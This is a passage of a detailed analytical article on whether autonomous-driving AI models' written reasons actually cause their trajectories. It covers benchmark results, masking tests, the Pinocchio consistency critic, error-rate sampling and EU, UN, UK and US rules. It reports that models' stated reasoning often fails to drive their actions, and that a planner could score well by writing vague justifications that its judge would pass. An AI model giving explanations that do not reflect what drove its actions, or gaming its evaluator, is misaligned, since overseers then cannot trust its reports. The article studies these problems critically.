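Without human review, such datasets probably contain many reasons that cite a visible but irrelevant object. Dataset builders could have people check a random sample and publish the share of reasons that give the wrong cause.

Only 47% of the 3,189 moments produced any question about an active object. In many of the others, the most accurate explanation may have been that nothing in particular was affecting the car, so requiring a reason for every action may be a problem.

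### What the 13 models got right

The final benchmark uses 815 of these moments, chosen for variety and causal complexity. Ten of the models Chembu and colleagues tested were built for driving, and three were general vision-language models. The table shows their accuracy on the questions and their average distance (ADE) from the human driver's recorded path over three seconds:

| Model | Questions correct | Distance from recorded path |
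|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
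| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m |

About 83% of the questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options, so random guessing would score

0.833 × 1/2 + 0.167 × 1/4 ≈ 45.8%

The best model scored 25 points above chance, and four models scored below it. A score below chance can partly reflect answer formatting rather than poor understanding, because answers that the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION scored zero on the four-option questions, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to its output format, but it scored 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions.

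Some models also seem to have favoured one answer. When asked whether removing a distractor would change the car's behaviour, a model should answer "no". Alpamayo 1.5 was right on 38% of these questions and SimLingo on 24%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. ORION was right on 80%, but two language models that graded its written reasoning gave it an average of 0.19 out of 2, so it may have just answered "no" often. Scores for always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would have been more informative baselines than random guessing.

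On average, the driving models did 6.8 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general models did 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving-specific training teaches models to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as relevant, but the same tendency to answer "yes" could produce a similar gap.

### What driving-specific training cost

Four of the driving models could be compared with a general model from the same family as the one their developers had started from:

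| Driving model | General model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.3 points |
| RecogDrive | InternVL-3.5-8B | −8.7 points |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL-8B | −11.2 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cosmos-Reason-2 | −33.7 points |

The match is not always exact, since RecogDrive started from InternVL3, an earlier version of the model in the table. But OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA started from the same model and scored nine points apart, so the training method evidently matters.

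Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo 1.5 lost the most because NVIDIA rewarded it for giving reasons that matched its trajectories, which could have discouraged reasoning about anything other than ordinary driving. OpenREAD's training instead rewarded correct answers regardless of its trajectory. The idea is plausible, but it rests on comparing three models with different reward designs, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward to test it.

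### Good answers and good trajectories

Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and distance from the human driver's recorded path was about −0.1. The correlation would be strongly negative if models that understood the scene better also planned better. UniDrive-VLA stayed closest to the recorded path but ranked seventh on the questions.

With only 13 models, this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. The approximate 95% confidence interval, −0.62 to 0.48, is consistent with a fairly strong relationship. Some of the models were also tested on unfamiliar data. ORION and SimLingo, for instance, were trained on driving data from the CARLA simulator. The result does show that a manufacturer can't judge how well a model identifies causes from its trajectory error, or assume that a model that identifies causes well also plans well.

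A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular model uses its reasoning when it plans. Chembu and colleagues tested that separately.

### The masking test

The researchers tested two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, on a single scene in which the car accelerates through a green light at an open intersection. They replaced each model's reasoning with five contradictory versions, in which a pedestrian approached the crosswalk, the light turned red, or the car accelerated, turned left, or turned right. If the reasoning controlled the trajectory, the five paths would diverge.

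The researchers then repeated the test while *masking*, or hiding, the images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both:

| Other inputs available | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD | The two general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | No effect | Some effect | Meaningless paths |
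| Neither | No effect | Clear effect | Meaningless paths |

Contradictory reasons made no visible difference to any model that could use the images. OpenREAD began to follow the text only when it no longer had the images. Removing the reasoning altogether, while keeping the images and motion history, barely changed the driving models' paths.

The finding for Alpamayo 1.5 conflicts with larger tests. Manalu and colleagues found that reversing the model's stated decision moved its path somewhat across 349 real events, and Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found clear effects in CARLA. A green light at an open intersection may have outweighed the text, but that doesn't explain why the text still had no effect when the images and motion history were removed. Perhaps the edited text never reached the part of the model that plans the path, or the path was already too distorted to interpret. Chembu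 and colleagues judged the spread of the paths from plots and gave no distances, so the larger tests are better evidence about this model.

The main text limits the finding to "these four models on this scene", but an appendix concludes more broadly that current driving VLAs produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes models that work this way, but Alpamayo's trajectory decoder does receive the reasoning trace. One scene can show that a model can ignore its reasoning, but not how often this happens.

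### What would have happened was never recorded

nuScenes contains what the driver did when the light was green. Nobody can return to that moment and turn the light red, as researchers can in a simulator. For questions of this kind, Chembu and colleagues therefore had to construct the "correct" trajectory.

Claude Opus 4.6 first placed the road users where the changed scene required them. It then built the car's path one position at a time, at half-second intervals. Software checked every position for collisions, distance from the lane and abrupt changes of speed or direction, and smoothed the finished path. A final check rejected 177 of 1,177 trajectories for collisions or leaving the road.

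These checks show that a path is possible, but not that the driver would have taken it. Suppose a car travelling at 6 m/s has to stop within 9 m for a pedestrian. One driver brakes evenly for three seconds. Another waits half a second and then brakes a little harder for two seconds. Both stop at the same place, but the ADE between their paths at half-second steps is about 0.42 m. When the questions described a change to the current scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.70 m from the constructed trajectories on average and UniDrive-VLA was 2.90 m. The 0.20 m difference between the models could come from the choice of reference trajectory.

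WiseAD had the smallest error on these questions, 1.97 m, and Chembu and colleagues say it was the only model that adapted its path in proportion to the change. That conclusion depends on the constructed trajectories. Four other models had smaller errors on these questions than on the original scenes, but Chembu and colleagues attribute this to short, generic paths and poor predictions on the original scenes.

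Another weakness is that the change was described only in the text. In one question, the model had to suppose that a person had stepped onto the crosswalk, but the images showed no such person. ORION's trajectories stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of such cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34%. Counting unchanged trajectories requires no reference trajectory, since it compares a model with itself. But an unchanged trajectory may not be a fault, because a car should generally rely on its cameras over a sentence about an imaginary pedestrian.

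The other main findings, which don't use the constructed trajectories, are the accuracy scores, the losses after driving-specific training, the distances from the recorded path and their lack of correlation with accuracy, and the masking test. The accuracy scores still depend on people's judgment of what would have happened, because labeling an object "active" is a claim that the car would have behaved differently without it. The 0.82% audit shows that reviewers agreed on these judgments, but no recording can confirm that they were right.

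*CoLT-Drive* (2026) avoids the need for one correct path. It inserts a rare object into a real driving image and lists every acceptable combination of speed and steering decisions, so braking early and braking late can both count as correct. Models ranked similarly on these edited images and on real ones, with a correlation of 0.93. But the benchmark tests broad decisions rather than trajectories, and someone still has to decide which decisions are acceptable.

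Manalu and colleagues' object-removal test is better suited to testing faithfulness because it compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't require a correct answer.

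## Training a model to give consistent reasons

Tests that edit a reason or remove an object measure the link between reasons and trajectories in a finished model. In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, published an attempt to strengthen that link during training. They built Pinocchio, a *critic* (a model that scores another model's outputs), to check whether the parts of a reasoning trace are consistent with each other. They then used its scores to reward a driving model.

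### Better trajectories without better reasons

The researchers first examined whether reinforcement learning had improved Alpamayo's reasons. On 200 clips of recorded driving, one annotator compared the reasons from a version trained only by imitation with those from a version also trained by reinforcement learning. For each clip, the annotator judged whether the two reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

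The trajectory often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer reason. It also improved in clips where neither reason fitted the scene, and in some where the older reason was better.

Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasons and trajectories inconclusive, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. When the trajectory improved but the reason stayed the same, the model may have ignored the reason, or it may have learned to follow it more accurately. Better following is a less likely explanation for clips where the reason got worse and the trajectory improved. But only one person judged the 200 clips, and some of the six categories contain few of them.

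### Functional and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is *functional* if it improves the driving, whether or not it is faithful. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning was functional because it brought the model's trajectories closer to human paths, but the trajectories changed little when Manalu and colleagues changed the reasons. Conversely, a model that always carried out its written decision but often misjudged who has right of way would have faithful reasoning and drive badly.

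Reasoning can improve driving even when the model writes nothing in the car. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes models that learn from written reasons during training and later drive with little or no text. This may be enough for a manufacturer that only wants better driving, but an engineer who reads the reasons to find a fault needs them to be faithful.

Foutter and colleagues expect faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, where a model has few similar examples to imitate.

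### Five checks on one trace

Their planner writes a trace in three parts: a scene description s, a justification j for the manoeuvre, and a decision d, which consists of one speed label and one steering label from fixed lists. It then outputs a trajectory a of 24 positions over six seconds. With x for the images and other inputs, an ideally faithful model would work as a chain:

p(a, s, j, d | x) = p(s | x) × p(j | s) × p(d | j) × p(a | d)

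Here x is missing from the last term, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the text. No practical planner could meet this standard strictly, because the labels "yield" and "lane keeping" don't specify where the crosswalk is or how the road bends. The planner in the study still has the images when it produces the trajectory.

The researchers therefore check whether the parts fit together. R(u, v) is 1 if v is consistent with u, and 0 if it isn't. The consistency of the whole trace is the product

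F = R(x, s) × R(s, j) × R(j, d) × R(d, a) × R(j, a)

Suppose the car approaches the crosswalk at 40 km/h. The planner describes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, writes that the car must stop completely to let her cross, and decides to yield and keep its lane. Its planned trajectory slows the car to 15 km/h but never stops it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the scene description fit the images? | 1 |
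| Does the justification follow from the scene description? | 1 |
| Does the decision follow from the justification? | 1 |
| Does the trajectory carry out the decision? | 1 (slowing counts as yielding) |
| Does the trajectory carry out the justification? | 0 (the car doesn't stop) |

F = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, so the trace is inconsistent. Without the last check, the trace would have passed, because "yield" covers both slowing and stopping.

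In practice, the researchers' scoring instructions replace one of these checks with a check of whether the justification fits the camera image, regardless of the scene description. A justification about the pedestrian would therefore pass even if the scene description mentioned only a parked van, provided both were in the image.

### Why a consistent trace can be unfaithful

If the trajectory does stop, all five checks pass and F = 1. But the planner might still have stopped because of the shadow across the lane, without using the text, so a consistent explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

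Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is at least necessary for faithfulness, assuming the checks are perfect. This is convincing for the decision and the trajectory, since a trajectory that really came from "yield" shouldn't speed up, but less so for the scene description. If a planner mistakes a signpost for a cyclist, describes a cyclist and brakes for that reason, its trace is faithful but fails the check against the images. The argument holds only if a step that depends on the previous one also makes sense, which can be false when a model misperceives the scene.

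The researchers consider edits to the trace generally impractical to optimise directly, so they train for consistency instead. They could still have used such edits to test the finished planner, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models. They report no such test, so their "faithfulness" scores measure only consistency.

### From five checks to a reward

Pinocchio is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, that the researchers trained on 40,000 traces from four equal sources:

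- Reasons that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for recorded human driving.
- Traces from the planner itself, after it had learned by imitation.
- Traces in which the researchers had replaced one part with the same part from another scene.
- Traces into which Gemini had written one deliberate contradiction.

Gemini then labelled each check as passed or failed. For check i, Pinocchio outputs a probability cᵢ that the pair is consistent, and the planner's reward is

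−ADE + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅ + format

The format term is +1 for a correctly structured output and −10 otherwise. The logarithms turn one clear contradiction into a large penalty, much as a single 0 makes the whole product 0. The logarithms of five probabilities of 0.95 add up to −0.26. If one of the probabilities drops to 0.05, the sum falls to −3.20, which penalizes the planner as much as another 2.9 m of trajectory error.

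### What the training improved

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. For comparison, they trained four other planners from the same starting point with different rewards:

| Reward | ADE | Passed all checks | Scene description fitted the image | Trajectory fitted the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
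| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Match with a reference reason | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reason that raises confidence in the trajectory | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Own reason compared with swapped reasons | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio and trajectory accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The Pinocchio planner's rate of passing all checks was 3.9 percentage points higher than that of the planner rewarded for matching a reference reason, and 18.0 points higher than that of the planner rewarded for trajectory accuracy. The study's headline improvements of 4% and 18% are these differences, rounded. On about 15,000 US scenes, the differences were 2.4 and 17.4 points. The Pinocchio planner's average trajectory error was 0.16 m larger than that of the planner rewarded for accuracy. It failed at least one check in 39% of the German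 scenes.

The Pinocchio planner's smaller lead was over a planner trained with only part of NVIDIA's method. That planner's reference-reason reward used the grading prompt from *Alpamayo-R1*, but its training left out the separate reward for agreement between reason and action. The Pinocchio planner's advantage was in that agreement, so a planner trained with all of NVIDIA's rewards might have matched it.

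The Pinocchio planner also described the scene less accurately than the reference-reason planner. Its descriptions failed the check against the image in 31% of scenes, compared with 23% for the reference-reason planner. Passengers might prefer the reference-reason planner despite its lower consistency score, because it would less often mention things that weren't there.

### Who judged the reasons

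The critic, Pinocchio, was not independent of the final judge, Gemini. Gemini wrote the reasons from which the planner first learned. It also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so Pinocchio learned to reproduce Gemini's judgments. The planner therefore learned to score well with a model trained to imitate its final judge, an advantage that none of the planners with other rewards had.

Four people also labelled 100 traces. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, which supports using it as a labeller. But those traces came from the critic's dataset, not from the finished planners, so the comparison can't show whether the planner had learned to write explanations that Gemini would pass but people wouldn't find convincing. People could have settled this by grading a sample of the final outputs without knowing which planner had produced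 them.

Gemini's instructions also allowed a justification to pass if it made no specific claim about speed or direction. "Proceed with caution" would therefore pass with almost any trajectory. A planner could raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, and the percentages in the table would not distinguish this from a real improvement.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the data it receives. When Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a trajectory's raw positions and motion, it caught 18 of 26 mismatches with the stated reason and raised 15 false alarms. When they added positions relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and raised four false alarms. Gemini received a camera image and an overhead plot of the path, but no lane map, so it may have misjudged some manoeuvres on bends.

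### Hazards added to real images

To test rare events, Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to each front-camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's outputs before and after the edit:

| | Reason responded correctly | Trajectory responded correctly | Consistent response overall |
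|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio planner | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Reference-reason planner | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trajectory-accuracy planner | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 is 7.6% against 4.6%, or about five scenes against three. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 3–17% and 2–13%, so the difference could easily be chance. Gemini, the judge, may also have favoured the Pinocchio planner, which had learned from Gemini's reasons. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models used as judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model.

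The Pinocchio planner's trajectory responded correctly to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its stated reason was correct in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the trajectory was therefore correct even though the reason was not. This suggests that some information about the hazard reached the trajectory directly from the image, bypassing the reason. Consistency checks can't rule out this kind of bypass.

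The test provides little evidence about rare events on real roads. A real cyclist takes a second or two to fall and may be half hidden, but each hazard in the test appears in a single edited frame. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so some failures may be reactions to unfamiliar images rather than to the hazards. The test was also open-loop, and Gemini judged whether a response was logical, not whether it would have prevented a collision. The researchers treat the scores as a directional signal, not a measure of driving ability. Recordings of real emergencies would be a better test, even if they contained fewer kinds of hazard.

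### Rewarding dependence on the reason

A planner can earn a consistency reward without using its text. Language-model researchers have tried to reward dependence on the text directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes a random reasoning step during training and rewards the model if its answer changes. *CASE* (2026) strengthens the path from the reasoning to the answer and weakens the direct path from the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also aims to make relevant information pass through the reasoning.

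For driving, swapping in a reason for a different manoeuvre would be a better test than deleting text. A model like AutoVLA, which reacts more to missing text than to changed meaning, could earn a reward based on deletion even if the meaning of its reasons had little effect on its driving.

Foutter and colleagues tried a reward that favoured outputs in which the planner was more confident of its trajectory after its own reason than after reasons for other manoeuvres. The planner trained with it passed all the consistency checks in 43.9% of scenes, barely more than the 43.4% with the accuracy reward. This small difference doesn't show that the reward failed, because the checks don't measure how much the trajectory depends on the reason.

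Making a car's driving depend more on its stated reasons could also make it more dangerous. In Uber's simulator tests, false reasons led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit pedestrians even though it could still use its cameras. If a planner received camera information only through its text, it could not brake for a pedestrian the text left out.

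## What evidence would justify using explanations in deployed cars

A manufacturer that wants its cars to explain their actions has to know how often the explanations are wrong in ordinary traffic. Wayve and NVIDIA did not publish this error rate for their road tests. Experiments on recorded scenes can't measure it either, because researchers usually chose the scenes. What counts as an error, and how many are tolerable, depends on who receives the explanation.

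### Passengers, engineers and investigators

A passenger needs a short, correct reason while the event is still going on. The reason should also be what actually made the car act. Somebody who hears "slowing for the pedestrian" will expect the car to slow for the next pedestrian too, and that expectation is dangerous if the car was reacting to a shadow.

Timing matters even more to a driver who has to supervise the car, because an explanation can't help if it appears after the time to take over has passed. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) note that the driver usually has only a few seconds.

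An engineer can wait for an explanation and can tolerate some wrong ones if there is a way to test them. The explanations have to be faithful often enough to direct the engineer to the right part of the software.

Omeiza and colleagues put regulators and insurers in a separate group from engineers and passengers. Accident investigators and courts have similar needs, which the *Molly problem* illustrates. In this thought experiment, a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the International Telecommunication Union, asks what data the public would expect the car to have recorded. Most people in an accompanying survey believed that a self-driving car would stop, call the police and record the accident. The report notes that cars did not fully have these abilities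 and that the law might not require them.

Balcombe (2021), who chaired the ITU group behind the report, lists what the software should be able to explain afterwards:

- whether it understood the situation
- whether it understood the hazards
- whether it carried out the right action to reduce the risk
- whether its behaviour endangered anyone

Suppose the car's record shows that it began to brake 0.4 seconds before the impact, with "pedestrian" as the reason. That reason could be true, or the car could have braked for a shadow and never detected the pedestrian. Investigators could settle this by running the same software on the stored camera images with the pedestrian edited out. If the software still braked, the recorded reason would be wrong. If a van was parked nearby, they could also edit it out to find out whether it had delayed the braking.

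Crash investigators need evidence about the particular crash, so the explanation has to be tied to the car's logs of that event. A low error rate in ordinary traffic would not be enough, because crashes often happen when the software has misjudged the scene, and its explanations may be least reliable in those cases.

### What to count, and how to check it

The manufacturer should define an explanation error before it collects any data:

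| User | The explanation is wrong if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or supervising driver | It cites something that isn't there, gives the wrong cause or action, or comes too late | Video, the car's actual movements, and reruns for a sample of events |
| Engineer | The stated cause did not affect the planner's output | Rerun the stored inputs without that cause |
| Investigator or court | As for the engineer, or nobody can match it to the logs and software version | The same rerun, using the logs of that event |

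The events should come from live traffic, and software should pick them at random. It could log every lane change, unplanned stop and firm use of the brakes, whether or not the car gave a reason, and then draw a sample. If engineers chose the events, as they did in the CW-Net trials, nobody could calculate an error rate. A model like Alpamayo can produce ten reasons a second, so all the reasons it produces as the car approaches one crosswalk should count as one event.

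Reviewers should watch the video and write down the likely cause before they read the car's explanation, because a convincing explanation could influence their judgment. They should then compare the explanation with the logs, including any record of a backup system overruling the planner. In the CW-Net trials, such a system stopped the car for a cyclist, so an explanation based on the planner alone would have been wrong.

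For a random subset of events, engineers should also remove the stated cause and rerun the planner, as researchers have already done with recorded scenes. They first need to check that rerunning it on the unedited inputs reproduces the original trajectory. This is hard because Alpamayo's trajectory decoder starts from random numbers. The car would have to store those numbers, or engineers would have to repeat each run many times and compare the averages. Some events will remain undecided, for example when a red light and a stopped vehicle were each enough to make the car stop. The manufacturer should report these separately instead of counting them as correct.

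A system can lower its error rate by explaining only easy events. Suppose it explains 2,000 of 10,000 events and gets 20 wrong. Its error rate is 1%, but if all 2,000 were stops at red lights, the result doesn't show how often it is wrong at crosswalks. Manufacturers should therefore publish the share of events explained along with the error rate.

Sometimes the car should give no explanation. Reviewers could mark the events in which it lacked evidence for a reason, or in which nothing in particular affected it, and measure how often it gave a reason anyway. They should also count how often it gave no reason when it had a good one. CausalDriveBench suggests that events without a clear cause may be common.

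The test has to be repeated in each new city, where signs and road layouts may differ, and after each software update that could affect the planner or the explanations. An update may improve the driving and still break the link between the reason and the trajectory. Rerunning old recordings can reveal some of these changes without new driving, but it can't replace a new sample, because the updated car will drive differently and meet different situations.

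### How many events are enough

Suppose that a share p of explanations is wrong and that errors are independent. The probability of finding no errors in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 300 events, a manufacturer can therefore claim an error rate below about 1%. To claim 0.1%, it needs 3,000 events without an error. Any errors it finds increase the number of events it needs:

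| Errors found | Events needed to support 1% | Events needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The manufacturer has to fix the number of events in advance. If it kept adding events until the result passed, the bound would be too optimistic.

Even a 1% error rate may be too high for passengers. If a car gives 20 explanations per ride, about 18% of rides would include at least one wrong explanation (1 − 0.99²⁰). At a 0.1% error rate, about 2% would. In simulator studies, wrong explanations made people more anxious and less willing to rely on the car, but no study has established an acceptable error rate.

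The driving distance needed to collect enough events depends on how often they occur. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle once per 1,000 km. Collecting 300 such events would take about 300,000 km of driving, and collecting 3,000 would take 3 million km. A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 200 km a day would need 15 days for the smaller sample and 150 days for the larger one. If the event occurred only once per 100,000 km, even 300 events would take that fleet more than four years, and the manufacturer would probably have updated the software many times by then.

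Rare events need their own results. If one event in 1,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. Even if all three explanations were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate in emergencies would be 63%. The full sample could still support a claim that the overall error rate is at most 0.1%, but it would provide almost no evidence about emergencies, the events that matter most. Manufacturers should collect extra emergencies from the whole fleet and report the results for them separately.

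Two practical problems make the bounds weaker. Events from the same drive are not fully independent, because a dirty camera or a confusing street can spoil several explanations in a row. With m events per drive, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly errors in the same drive go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 300 events come from 30 drives and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only about 107 independent events, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. It would be better to take one event from each of 300 drives.

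Reviewers also miss errors. If they detect a share s of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(sn). The best automatic judge in Yu and colleagues' study detected about 81% of mismatches. At that rate, 300 events without a detected error would give a bound of about 1.2%.

### What cars on the road give as reasons

Waymo has put Google's AI assistant Gemini in its robotaxis. Passengers can use it to change the temperature or ask about a monument they are passing. Waymo (2026) says the assistant is independent of the driving software and "does not have access to real-time driving data". Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes it as entirely independent.

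Without driving data, the assistant couldn't give a faithful reason for a sudden stop, only a guess. Waymo apparently planned for this. Before the launch, the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions in the code of Waymo's app for the assistant not to explain, confirm, deny or speculate about the car's driving actions, according to Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025). The instructions may have changed since.

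In August 2025, the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto began supplying a vision-language-action (VLA) model with its i8 as driver assistance. The car displays some of the model's "thinking". When journalists asked why this took several seconds, the executive Lang Xianpeng said that the model ran about ten times a second and that the display showed extracts of "key thought processes", according to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025).

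That answers the worry about slow driving, but a reason that stays on the screen for seconds may describe a decision the model has already replaced. The extraction could also leave out the reasoning that mattered to the decision. Lang's answer does not show that even the full text controlled the trajectory.

In the interview, Lang gave performance figures for driving but no error rate for the displayed thoughts. Li Auto's previous system went about 200 km between interventions. Lang also said that accidents occurred once per 3.5 to 4 million km with driver assistance, compared with once per 600,000 km for Li Auto drivers without it. These accident rates are hard to compare because people may use assistance mainly on easier roads, and they still supervise it.

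More cars could soon display reasons for their actions. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* reports that manufacturers are now allowed to use Alpamayo 2 Super commercially. That permission is not evidence that the model's explanations are accurate enough to show passengers.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the rules mostly require manufacturers to record data and prove that their cars are safe. EU law comes closest to requiring an explanation.

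*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Occupants must receive "adequate information" wherever safe operation requires it. The car must notify them of major failures and planned safety stops, but it does not have to explain, for example, why it slowed at a crosswalk.

The car must also record certain events, including emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and system failures. For each one it must store the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The stored reason is the nearest thing to an explanation requirement, but a short code might satisfy it, and the data requirements include no test of whether the reason is faithful. An ordinary slowdown for a pedestrian isn't on the list of events. In Molly's case, the car would record the collision only if it detected that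 it had hit her.

These are the provisions as adopted in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about decisions based on their personal data. Omeiza and colleagues argued in 2021 that this should apply to self-driving cars, which can track where passengers travel. But a car's decision to brake for a shadow is not obviously based on anyone's personal data, so the GDPR may not give anyone a right to an explanation for it.

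In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the cars in use, and the cars must store safety-relevant data so that it is "available for oversight", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, quotes a requirement for "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when a user tries to activate a feature. Such feedback shows whether the system is on but doesn't explain why the car braked. The draft also required manufacturers to supply information that helps others interpret the recorded data.

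The UN rules come in two versions. The one on vehicle approval, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December because countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected both versions to enter into force about a month after its report, which was too early for Regulation 185.

Its technical details could matter more to investigators than any duty to explain. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the working group on data recorders agreed to require visual images in the record. Rerunning a planner that depends on cameras would require images from every camera it used, at sufficient quality.

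In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system of authorisation, licensing and supervision. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the UK's technical requirements, but the government still has to write much of the detailed legislation. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes how time-stamped records could show whether the automated system was in control during an incident. If it was, the company responsible for it would be liable, rather than the person in the car. Establishing who was in control does not require explaining why the car acted.

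According to Sidley, the United States had no comparable federal regulation in March 2026, and the UN rules do not automatically change US law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the powers of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarised the draft UN rules and asked for public comments on them. The summary covers driving performance, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but lists no duty to explain individual actions.

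### Whether safe driving and good logs would be enough

Regulators could reasonably decide that explanations are a distraction. Taxi drivers don't have to justify each time they brake, and driving safely matters more than explaining crashes well. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* points out that internal reasoning can be valuable even if people can't read it, as long as it helps the car avoid collisions. Writing reasons also took up most of Alpamayo-R1's planning time.

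This argument is largely convincing as it applies to passengers, because they lose little if the car gives no explanation, and unverified explanations may mislead them. A manufacturer could spend its testing budget on the driving and show passengers only simple facts that it can verify, such as the colour of the traffic light.

The argument is weaker for engineers, because a car can have a fault and still drive safely. The car in the CW-Net trials always stopped for the cyclist, so engineers could not have detected the planner's fault from its driving record, but the low "Close to cyclist" reading was a sign of it.

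It also takes a lot of driving to measure how often the worst outcomes occur. One possible limit given in the EU regulation is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same calculation as for explanations, showing with 95% confidence that cars meet this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day would need just over four years, with no major software changes during that time. Manufacturers therefore have to rely partly on other evidence, which can include tests of what makes the planner brake. Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as public trust.

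Good logs are essential, but explanations are still needed. An end-to-end model's log can show the input images and the output trajectory without showing which part of the scene mattered. To find that out, investigators have to change the inputs and run the model again. The car has to store enough data for this, but it doesn't have to write an explanation. The EU regulation recommends space for 2,500 timestamps to cover six months of use. Those entries could show when the car began emergency braking before it hit Molly, but investigators would also need the sensor data to find out why it braked so late.
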